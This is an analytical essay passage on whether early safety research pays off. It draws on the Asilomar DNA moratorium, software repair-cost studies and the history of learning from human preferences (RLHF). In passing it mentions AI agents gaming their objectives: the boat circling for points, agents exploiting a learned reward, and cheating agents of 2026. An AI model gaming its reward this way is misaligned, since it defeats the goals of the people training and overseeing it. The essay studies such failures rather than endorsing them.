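In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists called for a voluntary moratorium. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the moratorium covered experiments that gave bacteria new kinds of drug resistance and experiments that used genes from animal viruses. Everyone complied. In February 1975 scientists meeting at Asilomar in California ended the moratorium and recommended safety rules. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, made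 such rules a condition of its grants.

The danger turned out to be "effectively nonexistent", according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of the Asilomar conference. Experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. In the study itself, *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) notes that DNA often moves between species in nature, but that nobody at the conference knew this. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the call for a moratorium but soon changed his mind and voted against the organisers' document at the conference.

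If early safety work counts as a success only when the danger was real, Asilomar failed. But overestimating the danger did fairly little harm. The moratorium lasted about seven months, and officials relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated, so few restrictions remained by 2015. Some of the work was also useful because scientists from other fields had been entering molecular biology with little training in handling dangerous organisms. Berg considers the better physical precautions one of the conference's most important results. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, accept that the scientists greatly overstated the danger but still call the episode a "remarkable success story".

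Grace asked whether Asilomar was a precedent for work on AI risks that lie many years ahead. It is a weak precedent, because the technique already existed and the scientists could name the experiments that worried them. Asilomar is better evidence about temporary rules, and it suggests that a false alarm does limited damage if people can relax the rules when they learn more.

### What a late repair costs

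The best-known argument for early work comes from software engineering. Barry Boehm reported in 1976 that errors became much more expensive to fix the longer they stayed in a program. One chart in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* shows that an error in the requirements, which describe what a program should do, costs 40 times as much to correct by the time users test the program. Another shows a 100-fold rise before delivery for large projects and a smaller rise for small ones.

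These ratios matter because they determine how speculative early work can be. Suppose it costs c to prevent a fault early and k times as much to repair it late. Let p be the probability that the early work prevents a fault that would otherwise have occurred. Early work then saves money on average when

$$p\,k>1$$

If k is 100, early work is worthwhile even with a 2% chance of preventing a fault, but if k is 2, the chance has to be above 50%. Few people would claim a chance that high for research on a machine nobody has designed.

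*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced the evidence for Boehm's claim and found much less than the claim's fame suggests. Nearly every citation led back to his book or related work. One widely used table listed nine sources, but only Boehm's book contained data from real projects, and several of the others were invented examples.

They then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 in which the developers had logged the time they spent finding and fixing errors. The table gives the median minutes per error.

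| Where the error arose | Found in first review | Found in integration testing | Found in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

None of these increases was statistically significant. Only one comparison in the whole study showed a significant rise, a factor of three for planning errors that developers found when testing individual parts of a program. Even the slowest tenth of repairs showed nothing close to a 40-fold increase.

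However, most of these projects were small. They included banking systems, web portals and some medical devices. A typical project had six or seven people and lasted about two months, so an error found "late" had often been there for only a few weeks. Data collection also stopped before delivery, so the study can't show what it costs to repair a program that customers already use. Every project followed the Team Software Process, a disciplined method that includes personal reviews and inspections by colleagues, and developers removed 44% of the errors before they began coding. The study therefore shows that late repairs can be cheap in projects that invest in early checks, but not what happens without those checks.

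Menzies and colleagues think their result may not apply to complex systems or those that need high assurance, where late repairs may still be very expensive. Their example is an aircraft carrier, whose basic design is hard to change, though engineers can keep revising the software for its radar displays. They also mention a safety-critical missile defence system with a million lines of code, where design changes took only about twice as much effort as later kinds of change. Boehm attributed this to the team's early work on the riskiest parts of the architecture.

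For planning systems, the result probably applies to faults that engineers can correct in one place, such as a missing term in a written objective. It is less likely to apply to faults in how a large model learned its behaviour, because no single line of code contains the mistake.

Repair costs also leave out the harm that a fault does before anyone repairs it. If H is that harm, early work is worthwhile when

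$$p\,(kc+H)>c$$

Uber's engineers could probably have removed their car's one-second braking delay as easily after the crash in Tempe as before it, so k was close to 1. Waiting still did great harm, because a woman died in the crash. If a harm is irreversible, H could justify early work even when late repairs are no harder than early ones. But if p is zero because the research doesn't fit the eventual design, even a very large H doesn't justify doing it early.

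### Learning from human preferences

One piece of early AI safety research clearly did fit later designs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published long before ChatGPT, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught agents tasks whose objectives are hard to write down. One reason they gave for the work was the safety concern that AI systems might pursue objectives that don't match human values. A year earlier, their co-author Dario Amodei had described the boat that circled for points.

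The agent first tries some behaviour. A person then watches two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices by giving each moment a reward. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

If two clips have the same total predicted reward, the probability that a person prefers the first is 50%. If the first clip's total is higher by 2, the probability is about 88%. The agent trains to earn as much predicted reward as it can while people keep comparing new clips. Their continuing feedback stops the agent from exploiting mistakes in the learned reward.

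The researchers tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots. With about an hour of a person's time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which nobody knew how to specify by hand. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its surroundings.

Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described how OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard part of training chatbots.

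Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) transferred from Atari to chatbots because it assumed little about the system. It needs only behaviour that people can compare and a system that can learn from reward. This is good evidence against the claim that safety research must wait for the final design. But RLHF trains a system to do what people rate highly, which may differ from what is good for them, and the cheating agents of 2026 show that it didn't solve the whole problem.

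### Whether it also sped up AI

Training a chatbot to follow instructions also makes it easier to sell. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* argues that this training method, RLHF, has undergone "capabilities capture", meaning that it has advanced AI's capabilities more than its safety.

Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Christiano and a critic tried to estimate how much RLHF had increased investment in AI, in the discussion of his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The critic thought that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and that RLHF was mostly responsible for ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought that ordinary training on good example conversations would have had a similar effect, and that people would soon have noticed anyway how capable language models had become.

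Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first appeared. Total investment in AI was perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Both guesses were rough personal estimates for the whole release, so the effect of RLHF alone would be smaller.

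Christiano's defence is that other people would soon have developed RLHF, so the early work did little to speed up AI. But if so, it also did little to make AI safer. Its benefit would then be the time it saved and whatever researchers learned in that time about the method's weaknesses.

Some of the follow-up work came too early. Christiano had expected more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to start working with fairly small language models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. He found this the most compelling argument that the early work had achieved little, because researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on methods suited to smaller models in the meantime.

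### Early theory

Developers of today's language-model agents make much less use of earlier theoretical work. Weld and Etzioni's rules work only if someone lists every effect of every action, and nobody can do that for an agent that browses the web. Krakovna and colleagues studied penalties for side effects, which require measuring how much the world differs from how it would otherwise have been. This is possible in a small simulated room but very hard in a company's computer network.

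Theory has been more useful for predicting failures than for preventing them. Barnett and Hubinger anticipated failures that researchers later saw in game-playing agents. Similarly, NASA's early check of the Remote Agent found the kind of error that later stopped it in flight.

It may also be too soon to judge. If LeCun succeeds in building planners with separate world models and cost functions, the work on constraints and side effects could become useful again, because engineers could build constraints and side-effect penalties into those cost functions. In 2018, learning from human preferences looked like a method for games and simulated robots, but it was later used to train language models.

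### The technologies that people remember

Examples can mislead, depending on who chose them and why. In a public debate in 2023, LeCun cited past fears about writing, the printing press and trains. He was right that those fears now look foolish, but the cases are well known because the technologies became safe and common. Few people would mention passenger airships, which airlines gave up after a series of disasters.

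Suppose people raised alarms about 100 technologies, and 70 of the alarms were false. If society abandoned 20 of the 30 dangerous technologies, 80 would remain in use. Someone who looked only at those technologies would find that 70 of the 80 alarms, or 88%, were false, although the true figure is 70%.

Advocates of early work can make the opposite mistake by listing only disasters that somebody predicted and leaving out the many predictions that came to nothing, along with the money and time spent on them. Learning from human preferences is a selected example too, because people remember it for its success. A fair estimate of p would start with all the safety research published in, say, 2017, and count how much of it developers later used.

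Successful precautions are also hard to recognise. Nobody outside the laboratories fell ill from the organisms that worried Berg, but this would have been true whether the organisms were harmless or were dangerous and well contained. Scientists learned that the organisms were harmless only because they kept studying them and relaxed the rules without causing harm.

The historical record can't include the most extreme failures, because every historian lives in a society that survived its technologies. Past recoveries are therefore weak evidence that people would recover from the next failure.
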